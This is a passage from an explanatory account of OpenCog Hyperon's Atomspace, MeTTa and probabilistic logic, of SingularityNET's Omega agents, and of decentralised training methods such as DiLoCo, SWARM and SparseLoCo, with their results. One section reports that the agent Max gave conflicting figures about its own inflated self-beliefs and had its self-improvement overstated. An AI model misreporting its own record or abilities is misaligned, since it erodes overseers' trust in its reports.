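*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) calls this memory the Atomspace. It is a "metagraph", a web of nodes and links in which a link can join other links as well as nodes. An ordinary graph can record that Ann is Bob's parent, and a metagraph can also record that Carol doubts it, by linking Carol to the whole statement. The designers considered an existing database but decided that AGI's requirements were too unusual.

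Programs for the Atomspace use a language called MeTTa, in which facts and programs have the same form. Here is a small example:

```
(parent Ann Bob)
(parent Bob Cat)
(= (grandchild $x)
   (match &self (, (parent $x $y) (parent $y $z)) $z))
!(grandchild Ann)
```

The first two lines store facts. The next two define a rule for finding a person's grandchild, meaning someone whose parent is that person's child. Words that begin with a dollar sign are blanks to fill in. The last line is a query for Ann's grandchild, and the software finds Cat by matching the pattern against the stored facts.

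The rule is also in the Atomspace, so another program can find it, inspect it and replace it with a better one. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) makes this central to the design. An AGI that stores its methods of thinking as knowledge could reason about those methods and change them, though the language doesn't guarantee that the changes would be improvements.

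Hyperon's design also includes language models. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a "Neural Space", through which a MeTTa program can query an outside neural network with the same kind of pattern matching it uses on the Atomspace. Logical reasoning could also guide the retraining of a language model. OpenCog had put less emphasis on language models in its early years, when none were good enough to be useful.

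### One inference in Probabilistic Logic Networks

Most of what people know is uncertain, and ordinary logic handles uncertainty badly. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which Goertzel and colleagues created, attach two numbers to each statement. The strength is roughly how often the statement holds, and the confidence reflects how much evidence that estimate is based on.

Half the animals in a hypothetical shelter are dogs, and half of all the animals enjoy walks. Among the dogs, 90% enjoy them. A group arrives from a farm, and 80% of these animals are dogs. What share of the new arrivals will enjoy walks?

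Call the farm animals *A*, dogs *B* and animals that enjoy walks *C*. Write *s*(*AB*) for the share of *A* that are also *B*, and *s*(*B*) for the share of all animals that are *B*. PLN's rule for deduction is:

*s*(*AC*) = *s*(*AB*) × *s*(*BC*) + (1 − *s*(*AB*)) × (*s*(*C*) − *s*(*B*) × *s*(*BC*)) / (1 − *s*(*B*))

The first part covers the dogs: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The fraction at the end is the share of other animals that enjoy walks. Dogs that enjoy walks make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the shelter. That leaves 0.05 among the half that are not dogs, or 10% of them. So the second part is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the answer is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

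The rule assumes that farm dogs are like other dogs. If they are old and tired, 0.74 is too high, and the formula would not show the error. But the system can keep a record of how it reached the figure, so that a person who knows the dogs can find the faulty step. That is harder with a language model, because its reasoning is spread over billions of weights.

An agent that updates its beliefs with new evidence also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, such as a rumour it hears repeatedly. SingularityNET's newest agents can do this with a rule from Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), which the AI researcher Pei Wang developed. Suppose 6 of 8 observations support a belief. Its strength is 6/8, or 0.75, and with the usual setting its confidence is 8/(8 + 1), or about 0.89. If 4 new observations all support it, the pooled strength is 10/12, about 0.83, and the confidence rises to 12/13, about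 0.92. But the rule pools the two sets only if they are independent. If the new observations came from the same source as the old ones, SingularityNET explains, the agent keeps whichever belief has the higher confidence.

### The Omega agents

In November 2025 the ASI Alliance released Hyperon's first alpha version, which let outside developers experiment with it. A few months later Patrick Hammer, a SingularityNET researcher, took up a challenge from Goertzel to make a better version of OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on a computer by itself. Hammer wrote the first version of his program, OmegaClaw, in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa and about a dozen lines of TypeScript. SingularityNET has since renamed it Omega.

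An Omega agent runs continuously, storing long-term memories in an Atomspace and reasoning over them with PLN and NAL. It uses an ordinary language model to handle language. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a set-up guide, has users get a key from a model provider before they start. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes the Hyperon part as a "thin but real" layer on top of standard models and says the agents still lack most of the learning and reasoning methods planned for Hyperon.

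The oldest agent, Max, has worked with about 60 AGI researchers since February 2026. Another, Oma, has been active since April in an open community of more than 8,000 people. On 8 December 2026 SingularityNET gave a first group of 100 invited testers access to Omega Hive, an open-source platform where teams of these agents work with people. When an agent makes a mistake, users can trace it to a stored belief, see who contributed that belief and correct it. This should help with errors in the symbolic memory, but an error inside the language model, such as misreading a sentence before storing it, is as hard to explain as in any other chatbot.

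Goertzel's best evidence for Max is a conversation about honesty. He had written a mathematical paper, mostly with GPT-5.5-Pro, which argued that deception and self-delusion rarely pay off for a sufficiently reflective AI. Max objected that the argument assumed an agent can detect its own dishonesty. It cited an earlier test in which it recorded seven beliefs about itself as honestly as it could, and a colleague's questions then showed that some were inflated. Goertzel agreed and added regular checks that compare an agent's beliefs across different contexts, whether or not the agent suspects a problem. Under the revised theorem, no penalty for hidden dishonesty helps if the checks can't detect any of it.

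It was a good objection, and Max connected it to a relevant event in its own records. But the conversation is weaker evidence than Goertzel suggests. Max first said the colleague had caught five out of seven inflated beliefs, and later said two out of seven. Goertzel quotes both figures without noting the difference, although Max used the second to estimate a quantity in the theorem. Goertzel also says in his essay's subtitle that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly", but in the message he quotes, Max reported that the new checks it had built were not yet running in its main loop.

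### What Hyperon's tests have shown

A single conversation can't show how capable a system is, and Goertzel acknowledges the lack of better evidence. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* describes a meeting of the Hyperon team in summer 2026, and in it Goertzel wrote that "we don't yet actually have that battery of cognitive tasks" for measuring progress toward AGI. Neither of his two essays compares an Omega agent's score with that of a leading model, or with that of the same language model without Hyperon. The second comparison matters more for judging the design, because without it nobody can tell how much of Max's ability comes from Hyperon and how much from the model that a large laboratory trained.

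The team has designed tests that could separate the two. The tests include a maze, a simulated garden for robots, a collection of software to repair, mathematical proofs and a virtual science laboratory. Developers would add one component at a time to an agent and compare the agent with and without it under the same conditions. To see how three components interact, they would test all eight combinations, from none to all three. They would also give an agent a perfect map of the maze to find out whether its mistakes come from a bad map or from bad planning.

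Goertzel wants tests that are hard to cheat. Each test would include narrow programs built for the task, for comparison, and deliberately bad agents that should score badly. A team of agents that sends ten times as many messages to produce the same result should lose points. He would not accept one impressive demonstration as progress, or a gain that disappears when the task changes slightly, so the honesty conversation would not count.

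The tests would feed a loop in which agents read a research paper, code its idea, measure the effect and keep or reject it. Many groups could run the loop separately, and their agents could exchange what they learn over SingularityNET's platform or the alliance's planned blockchain. Goertzel calls the possible result a "decentralized, self-improving global brain", reviving his idea from the 1990s. Each group would give its agents its own values, and he expects the network's values to become a blend of these. He calls the loop a hypothesis that "remains to be demonstrated", and lists ways it could fail, including tests that prove too expensive and components that don't work well together.

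This version of emergence is more plausible than the one from 2017, because the agents would share methods and memories instead of only selling each other finished work. It also depends less on the market. Max operated on SingularityNET's internal chat server and could have done the same work without the marketplace.

### Money, use and Goertzel's forecasts

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much people use the marketplace. The escrow contract publicly records deposits and withdrawals, but one withdrawal may cover a single call or thousands, and a provider can be its own customer. The number of listed services is no better a measure, since a service can stay in the registry without any buyers.

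In July 2024, SingularityNET committed $53 million to computing infrastructure for AGI research. At roughly $35,000 per data-centre GPU, that would buy about 1,500 GPUs, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra. Goertzel would reply that a design with explicit memory and logic needs less computing power, but his team has not yet run the tests that could support this claim.

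Control over the software is also fairly concentrated. According to SingularityNET's *OmegaClaw Core*, the SingularityNET Foundation in Switzerland develops the program, which it labels "experimental", and a company in Singapore distributes it. Anyone can copy and change the code, unlike OpenAI's. But they still need a language model, and the people who trained that model decided most of what it can do. Using an open-weight model would at least remove the risk of losing access to it.

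Goertzel has long predicted AGI. His 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", pointed to 2016, and his 2014 book of essays, with almost the same title, pointed to 2024. Both titles made the prediction conditional on a serious effort, and he could fairly say that nobody gave his approach the money it needed. Shorter-term plans were also too hopeful. The 2019 white paper included a plan to give Sophia, Hanson's humanoid robot, "a genuine model of mind" that year, as a step towards the robot feeling unconditional love. Seven years later, Goertzel described OmegaClaw as the first product of the Hyperon work that an ordinary person could simply chat with.

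In early 2024 Goertzel said that human-level AGI could plausibly arrive in three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. That forecast looks much better, and if GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, it was slightly too late. He expected AGI in the 2020s when many researchers thought it was much further away. However, the progress that made his dates look reasonable came from large neural networks, which he had considered insufficient, and they were trained by the kind of company he had hoped to make unnecessary. In the announcement of Omega Hive, he called his own system "not yet a human-level AGI".

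## From volunteer computing to training over slow connections, 2018 to 2023

Folding@home simulates the movements of proteins on volunteers' computers, and the Covid-19 pandemic gave many people a reason to join. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that the network grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. On 25 March 2020, its organisers announced that it had passed 10^18 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, according to Williams in *Crowdsourced Protein Simulation Exceeds Supercomputers' Power*. No supercomputer had reached that speed.

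Folding@home's exact speed depends on which devices count as active. Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, reported 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, a figure that includes every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days. Zimmerman and colleagues counted devices over three days, assumed that all of them had old chips, and still got a peak of 1.01 × 10^18. That was five times the peak of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer. The public clearly owned a significant amount of computing hardware, but protein simulation suits volunteer computing much better than AI training does.

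### Why training does not split like protein simulation

Folding@home's researchers found ways to break a very long simulation into short ones that run independently. A volunteer's computer downloads a "work unit", runs it for tens of minutes to a few days, and contacts the project's servers again only to return the result. If a volunteer switches the machine off, the project loses only that work unit.

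Training adjusts a model's weights in steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Many computers can share the work within a step, but they have to combine their results before the next step begins, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Early volunteer projects in AI mostly avoided having to combine results so often. Volunteers' computers played huge numbers of chess games to create training data for Leela Chess Zero, while one central server trained the model. MLC@Home had its volunteers train many small, independent models.

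Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take if home computers simply exchanged their results after every step. The estimate is for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

1. The training data contain 14.8 trillion text tokens, and each step uses a batch of 63 million. That makes about 235,000 steps.
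2. At each step, a node (one participant's computer or group of computers) sends a 32-bit number for every weight and receives one back. That is 2 × 671 billion × 32, or about 43 trillion bits.
3. At 60 million bits per second, the exchange takes about 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days.
4. 235,000 exchanges of 8.3 days each take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000.

This counts only communication time. The weights alone would also take up about 2.7 terabytes of memory at that precision, far more than any home computer has.

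### Two ways to divide the work

The 5,000-year estimate assumes data parallelism, with a full copy of the model on every node. From its share of the batch, each node computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and strength of the correction. If *k* nodes have equal shares, the software averages their gradients:

*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₖ*) / *k*

The average of the nodes' gradients equals the gradient one computer would get from the whole batch, so dividing the work this way doesn't make the model worse. But every exchange involves as much data as the model itself, and every node needs enough memory for the whole model.

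Pipeline parallelism divides the model itself between nodes. A neural network is a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. One node holds the first few layers and sends its output to the node with the next few, and so on until the last node produces a prediction. Corrections then travel back along the chain. No node needs enough memory for the whole model, and the nodes pass on the layers' outputs instead of a number for every weight. However, the chain runs only as fast as its slowest node and stops if any node leaves.

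Pipelines also affect who controls the finished model, because a participant who holds only some of the layers cannot run it alone. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Unextractable Protocol Models* to prevent any one participant from ever obtaining all of a jointly trained model.

### Learning@home: experts on home computers

Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, noted that the estimated $250 million cost of the cluster used for GPT-3 would buy 100,000 desktop computers at $2,500 each, with far more raw computing power. They designed a system, Learning@home, to train large neural networks on many such computers together.

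Learning@home relies on a kind of layer called a mixture of experts, which contains many small networks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for any given input. It puts the experts on different people's computers. A small program chooses which experts, often four, should handle an input and finds their addresses in a directory that the nodes maintain without a central server. If one expert doesn't respond, the system averages the outputs of the others. Nodes don't wait for each other, so they compute some corrections from slightly outdated weights. This does less damage than usual because two inputs will often use different experts.

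The tests were small. In one, Ryabinin and Gusev trained a language model with 256 experts under simulated delays averaging one second, with 10% of requests failing. The model still learned, and the failures helped slightly, probably because they made it harder for the model to memorise its small training set. They also ran the system on three rented machines in the eastern US, the western US and Europe, where it ran about as fast as in the simulations. The tests were good evidence that the design could tolerate slow connections, but they involved no volunteers and produced no useful model.

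Ryabinin and Gusev warned that hackers could add stolen computers to a network or hijack a legitimate project, and that one malicious expert could send corrupted results to its neighbours. They also expected volunteers to prefer exciting causes, so a project on pandemics would attract more computing power than one on soil science. Crowdsourcing would therefore change whose preferences decide which models get built, but the choice would still not be neutral.

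Later projects kept the idea of spreading experts across nodes, but the first run with real volunteers used ordinary data parallelism.

### Forty volunteers and a Bengali model

In *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (2021), Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues chose Bengali because it has more than 230 million native speakers but had few language models. They recruited 30 Bengali speakers and 10 other people, who together contributed 91 devices, and added 16 rented GPUs.

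Their main technique was to use very large batches. Each device worked at its own pace, and the devices exchanged gradients only after the group had processed the whole batch. A fast computer could contribute more examples than a slow one, and people could join or leave during training, but the result was still mathematically equivalent to large-batch training in a data centre. About twice a minute, the software recalculated which devices should compute gradients and which should use their faster connections to add them up.

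The model, which the participants named sahajBERT in a poll, had 17 million weights because it reused the same ones in many layers. This limited how much data the computers had to exchange. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as a comparison run on eight data-centre GPUs. sahajBERT classified Bengali news articles with 92.0% accuracy, against 90.1% for XLM-R, a model with 560 million weights that covered 100 languages and had needed 500 GPUs to train. XLM-R was slightly better at recognising names, scoring 96.5 to sahajBERT's 95.5.

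This is still one of the best arguments for volunteer training, because the volunteers made something useful that large companies had neglected. It is weak evidence about AGI, though, since DeepSeek-V3 has about 40,000 times as many weights. Diskin and colleagues also restricted the run to a list of approved participants, to keep out malicious ones and track contributions. As models grew, exchanging a full gradient even once per large batch became too slow, so later projects turned to pipelines or to DiLoCo.

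### SWARM and the advantage of wide models

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) found in *SWARM Parallelism* that pipelines become easier to run over slow connections as models get wider, with each layer handling longer lists of numbers. In their simplified model, a layer multiplies two *n* × *n* grids of numbers, which takes about *n*³ operations but produces only *n*² numbers to send on. Doubling *n* therefore means eight times as much computation but only four times as much communication. They call this difference in growth the square-cube law. In the wide layers of a real language model, doubling the width roughly quadruples the computation and doubles the communication, so the nodes also spend a larger share of their time computing.

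They tested this on GPUs connected at 500 megabits per second. The table shows how much of the time the GPUs were busy.

| Model | Width | No added delay | 100-millisecond delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 768 | 18% | 3% |
| "xxlarge" | 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-3 size | 12,288 | 82% | 60% |

A 100-millisecond delay is roughly what one would expect between continents. Data parallelism doesn't benefit from the law in the same way, because the size of each exchange grows with the number of weights.

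SWARM also made pipelines less fragile. Several nodes hold each part of the model, and a node can send its output to any node that holds the next part. If one disappears, another takes over its work. Every few minutes, nodes also move from underused parts of the pipeline to overloaded ones. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real arrivals and departures, these moves kept the pipeline at 96% of the best possible speed, compared with 83% without them. By the last hour, the figures were 89% and 45%.

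In SWARM's main experiment, 400 inexpensive cloud GPUs, which the provider could take back at any time, trained a language model for about four weeks. The model improved much like one trained conventionally on 128 more powerful GPUs. It had about 1 billion weights but reused them so heavily that training it took as much computation as training a 13-billion-weight model. The experiment showed that unreliable machines can train a fairly large model, but it used only machines from cloud providers and didn't test what happens when participants cheat. Pluralis Research has since developed pipelines that also compress the outputs passing between nodes.

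### DiLoCo, step by step

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, returned to data parallelism but made the exchanges rare. Training copies separately and then averaging them was an old idea, which researchers had reinvented several times since the 1990s, including as "local SGD" in 2018. Most earlier work exchanged results at least every 20 steps. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, wanted the copies to work alone for hundreds. Each round goes like this:

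1. **Copy the model.** Every node starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the data.
2. **Train alone.** Each node trains for *H* steps, usually 500, using a standard method called AdamW. Node *i* ends up with its own weights, θᵢ.
3. **Send the pseudo-gradient.** This is the total change the node made, with the sign reversed: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. **Average.** With *k* nodes, Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / *k*.
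5. **Apply the outer update.** The shared weights move in the average direction, with some momentum from earlier rounds. The nodes then copy the new weights and start again.

Written out in full, as in *SNOO* (2025), the outer update is:

new *b* = μ × old *b* + Δ

new θ = θ − η × (μ × new *b* + Δ)

Here *b* is the momentum, which starts at zero. Douillard and colleagues set μ to 0.9 and η, the size of the outer step, to 0.7.

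If a weight starts at 1.00 and one node changes it to 0.90 and another to 0.94, the pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, with an average of 0.08. In the first round, *b* is 0.08 and the weight falls by 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.08), or about 0.106, to 0.894, which is further than either node moved it. Averaging the two nodes' weights would have given 0.92 after the first round. If the next average is also 0.08, the weight falls by about 0.152, because momentum builds up when the nodes keep moving the weight in the same direction. Douillard and colleagues tried plain averaging with a tuned step size, and it performed poorly.

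The main experiment started with a small language model with 150 million weights that had already trained for 24,000 steps, and continued its training for another 64,000 steps on eight nodes. Each node had a different kind of web text, which makes the nodes' copies of the model more likely to drift apart. The table gives each model's perplexity. A perplexity of 15 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 15 equally likely tokens.

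| Method | Time | Computation | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 1× | 1× | 0 | 16.23 |
| Eight nodes, exchange at every step | 1× | 8× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| Eight nodes, DiLoCo | 1× | 8× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One node, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 0 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism with the same time and computation, while communicating 500 times less often. It also coped well with poor connections, as perplexity rose by only 2.1% when each node had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange. However, the last row shows that a single node training for eight times as long got better results than DiLoCo from the same amount of computation.

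The experiments covered models with 60 million to 400 million weights, when leading models were about a thousand times larger. They also assumed that all nodes were equally fast. The averaging step accepts whatever the nodes send, so a network of strangers needs a separate way to detect bad contributions.

Even 500 times less communication isn't enough to train the largest models over home connections. It would cut Epoch AI's figure of 5,300 years to about 11, so later projects also compress what they send. Each DiLoCo node must also have room for the whole model. The method therefore suits a group of universities or small data centres much better than a million people with laptops, which limits how widely it can spread power.

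### What more nodes cost

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested DiLoCo on models with up to 10 billion weights. They kept the total amount of training data fixed for each model size and divided it among one, two, four or eight nodes. With *N* weights and *M* nodes, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, roughly followed this formula:

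loss ≈ 19.2 × *N*^−0.0985 × *M*^0.0116

Going from one node to eight multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, or about 1.024. Loss falls very slowly as models grow, so making up for this 2.4% increase would take a model with about 28% more weights. The amount of training data rises in proportion, so the total computation grows by a factor of 1.28², or about 1.6. Epoch AI used the measured results from the same study and estimated a factor of 1.5, which means that splitting a run across eight nodes is like losing a third of the computing power.

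This seems to contradict Douillard and colleagues, who got better results with eight nodes than with one, but each extra node in their experiment added its own data and computing power. Even with these additions, going from eight nodes to 64 lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

If the trend continued, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as one node to produce an equally good model, but that is a very long extrapolation from eight nodes. The penalty also shrinks as models get larger. With eight nodes, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million weights, but 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion weights, DiLoCo with two nodes slightly outperformed ordinary training. Training on a few large nodes may therefore be almost as efficient as ordinary training, though training on thousands of small ones could be much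 less efficient.

Researchers have since improved most parts of the method. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the time between exchanges instead of fixing it in advance. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) changes how the nodes' updates are combined, and reports better results than the original with 8 to 128 nodes. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026), Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues replaced AdamW with methods that spread random errors more evenly across the weights. At 96 nodes, this gave up to 6% less degradation than existing methods, but they still found that dividing a fixed budget among more nodes makes the model worse.

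*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google DeepMind's successor to its own DiLoCo method, deals with slow or broken nodes by letting nodes work without waiting for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever nodes are ready and gives more weight to those from nodes that have processed more data. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, where each chip failed about once a year, dividing the system into 16 independent groups raised the share of useful work from 40% to 86%. No open network has close to 2.4 million chips, so Google DeepMind may have more use for this version than volunteers do.

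## Models trained across the internet, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, four start-ups used these methods to train five large language models over the internet. The biggest has 72 billion weights, about seven times as many as the first.

| Run | Published | Weights | Training material | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion text tokens | Approved participants |
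| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | The model's own answers to maths and coding problems | Anyone, by generating answers |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion text tokens | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion text tokens | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion text tokens | Anyone with a suitable consumer GPU, up to 60 at once |

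Even in the open runs, the organisers kept part of the work for themselves.

### INTELLECT-1: DiLoCo between data centres

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 as the first model of its size that contributors around the world trained together. Thirty companies and individuals in five countries lent machines. Up to 14 nodes worked at once, each with eight H100 data-centre GPUs, so the run never used more than 112 GPUs at a time.

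Following DiLoCo, each node trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then all the nodes exchanged pseudo-gradients, which took between 1 and 7 minutes. They rounded each number from 32 bits to 8 before sending it. Exchanging every 100 steps instead of every step, and in 8 bits instead of 32, cut the traffic by a factor of 400.

The nodes formed a ring, and each passed its numbers to the next. Ten billion changes at 8 bits each come to 80 billion bits, and every node in a ring has to send almost twice that. Connections between the nodes ranged from 500 megabits per second, at which this takes about five minutes, to 4 gigabits per second, at which it takes about 40 seconds. The slowest link holds up the whole ring, and connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring them and rearranged the nodes to avoid bad ones.

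The GPUs were busy 96% of the time when all the nodes were in the United States and 83% when they were spread over three continents. When a new node joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. Stopping was acceptable because nodes joined only every few days, but it would not work with volunteers who switch their computers on and off.

INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. Lidin and colleagues later tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which random guessing scores 25%. It scored 32.7%, while Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much data, scored 41.7%. The two scored almost the same on a harder set of school science questions. Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1's overall ability was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time trained with a similar amount of computation. This suggests that training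 over the internet did little harm to the model's quality, though a single comparison is weak evidence.

### INTELLECT-2: strangers generate the answers

For its next model, Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning, which is easier to divide among strangers. Much of the work consists of having the model attempt problems, and one computer can do this without waiting for another. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model, and trained it further like this:

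1. Central nodes sent the latest weights to the contributors through a set of relay servers.
2. Contributors' GPUs used those weights to generate answers to maths and coding problems, and software marked the answers.
3. Validators checked that the contributors had done the work properly.
4. The central nodes used the accepted answers to adjust the weights.

Contributors could use slightly outdated weights, so slow downloads didn't stop them from working. Some could take part with consumer GPUs, since generating answers takes less memory than training. More than 800 nodes contributed, according to Epoch AI.

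This kind of training compares each answer with others to the same problem. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average score is 0.25, so training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The system discarded such groups and had contributors generate more, which further increased their share of the work. They ended up doing four times as much computation as the central nodes.

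Contributors earned rewards for valid answers, so they could cheat by secretly running a smaller model to save money. To prevent this, the software recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A validator could then run the finished answer through the real model and compare fingerprints. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it, because a model can process a finished answer all at once but has to write a new one token by token. Making the fingerprints slowed contributors by about 1%.

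Validators also rejected any answer that ended where the model gave stopping a probability of 10% or less, because a contributor might have cut it short. To prevent contributors from picking easy problems, the software chose each problem with a formula based on the node's address, the training step and the number of answers already submitted, and validators could repeat the calculation.

It is less clear how much the network improved the model. Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 outperformed QwQ-32B, but QwQ-32B was already one of the best reasoning models of its size and had already been through reinforcement learning, so most of INTELLECT-2's ability came from QwQ-32B's developer. Better results on maths and coding, the subjects of the extra training, would also be a poor measure of the model's wider ability. The contributors never directly changed the model's weights. The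 run is good evidence that strangers can supply reliable training material, but much weaker evidence that they can produce a better model.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a conventional central cluster. That choice suggests the company found a cluster more practical for training a stronger model. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks INTELLECT-3's success is a step towards bigger decentralised runs.

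### Consilience 40B

Nous Research, another start-up, began training Consilience 40B in 2025 on a mixture of web text and code. The nodes training the model communicated after every step, instead of every hundred steps, but sent only the most important changes. Smaller changes accumulated on each node until they were large enough to send.

A common estimate of training compute is six FLOP per weight per text token. That gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP for INTELLECT-1 and 2.9 × 10^23 for the first run of Consilience, almost five times as much. Yet Lidin and colleagues found that Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their tests. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

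They worked for a competitor, Covenant AI, described Consilience as still in progress, and tested only a version from its first run. The low scores might reflect the communication method, the data or an unfinished training schedule, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. It does show that a network can use a lot of computing power to train a large model that still scores poorly.

### Covenant-72B: sending 1.6% of the changes

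Covenant-72B was larger still. It had 20 contributors at a time, who could join without anyone's approval. It was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for AI work, though Covenant later broke with Bittensor. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, before exchanging changes to the weights with the others. Sending a 32-bit number for each of the 72 billion weights would have taken almost six hours at 110 megabits per second, so the changes needed far more compression than INTELLECT-1's.

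The method, SparseLoCo, sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later. For participant *r*, with shared weights θ:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

cᵣ = Q(Top-k(β × eᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ − cᵣ

new θ = θ − α × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_R) / R

The first line is DiLoCo's pseudo-gradient. In the second, the participant adds *eᵣ*, a store of changes it has not yet sent. "Top-k" keeps only the largest values, and *Q* rounds them to 2 bits. In the third, the participant stores whatever it did not send. In the last, everyone averages the *R* compressed contributions and uses the result to update the shared weights. Lidin and colleagues set β to 0.95, so old unsent changes slowly fade. They set α to 1, then lowered it to 0.65 when progress stalled late in the run.

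The store keeps small but consistent changes from being lost. Suppose training moves one weight by 0.01 in every round, which is too small a change to send. The stored value is 0.01 after one round, 0.0195 after two and about 0.08 after ten, and it may eventually be large enough to send. Changes that keep reversing direction mostly cancel out.

SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 values from each, or about 1.6%. For one block:

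- Without compression: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
- With compression: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
- Reduction: 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146 times

The 12 bits record each value's position in the block, since 2^12 = 4,096. Positions therefore make up most of the message. In theory 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but packing them that tightly took too much work.

The average exchange took 70 seconds, which left the GPUs computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report this time for connections of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these figures are inconsistent. One participant's compressed changes come to about 16 billion bits, and with 20 contributors, each had to download the changes of 19 others, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. If the speeds were actually in megabytes, which are eight times larger, the downloads would take about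 75 seconds, but participants would have needed connections of around 4 gigabits per second, which few homes have.

### How Gauntlet scores contributions

Covenant uses a system called Gauntlet to reject useless or harmful contributions. A validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies one participant's changes and measures the loss again. The more the loss falls, the better the score.

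Testing every participant thoroughly in every round would take too long, so the validator tests some of them on a little text each round and keeps a running rating for each, much as online games do for players. It also runs quick checks on everyone, such as whether a participant started from the current weights. Before averaging, the software scales each accepted contribution relative to the median size, so that nobody can dominate the result by sending very large numbers.

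The easiest way to cheat would be to download another participant's changes and resubmit them, since participants put their changes in online storage that the others can read. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of the training data. Training on a text usually improves a model more on that text than on others, so honest work should lower the loss more on the participant's assigned text than on random text. A participant whose changes do the opposite gets a negative score.

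Copied changes were made using another participant's text, so they should have no particular advantage on the copier's text. They might still pass the test by chance about half the time, but a participant who fails that often will soon have a poor rating. The system allows portions of text to overlap, and the test is weaker when they do.

Press accounts correctly reported that the run had about 70 contributors but never used more than 20 at once. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, and the validator accepted changes from 16.9 of them. The others could step in when somebody left. Over the whole run, at least 70 different network identities contributed. Lidin and colleagues call this a minimum because identities can change hands, though one owner could presumably also hold several. With eight GPUs per participant, an average round used at least 135 GPUs.

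### Covenant-72B's results

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before any tuning for chat. K2, which the LLM360 project trained in an ordinary cluster, is unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion weights) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
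| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts and common sense) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
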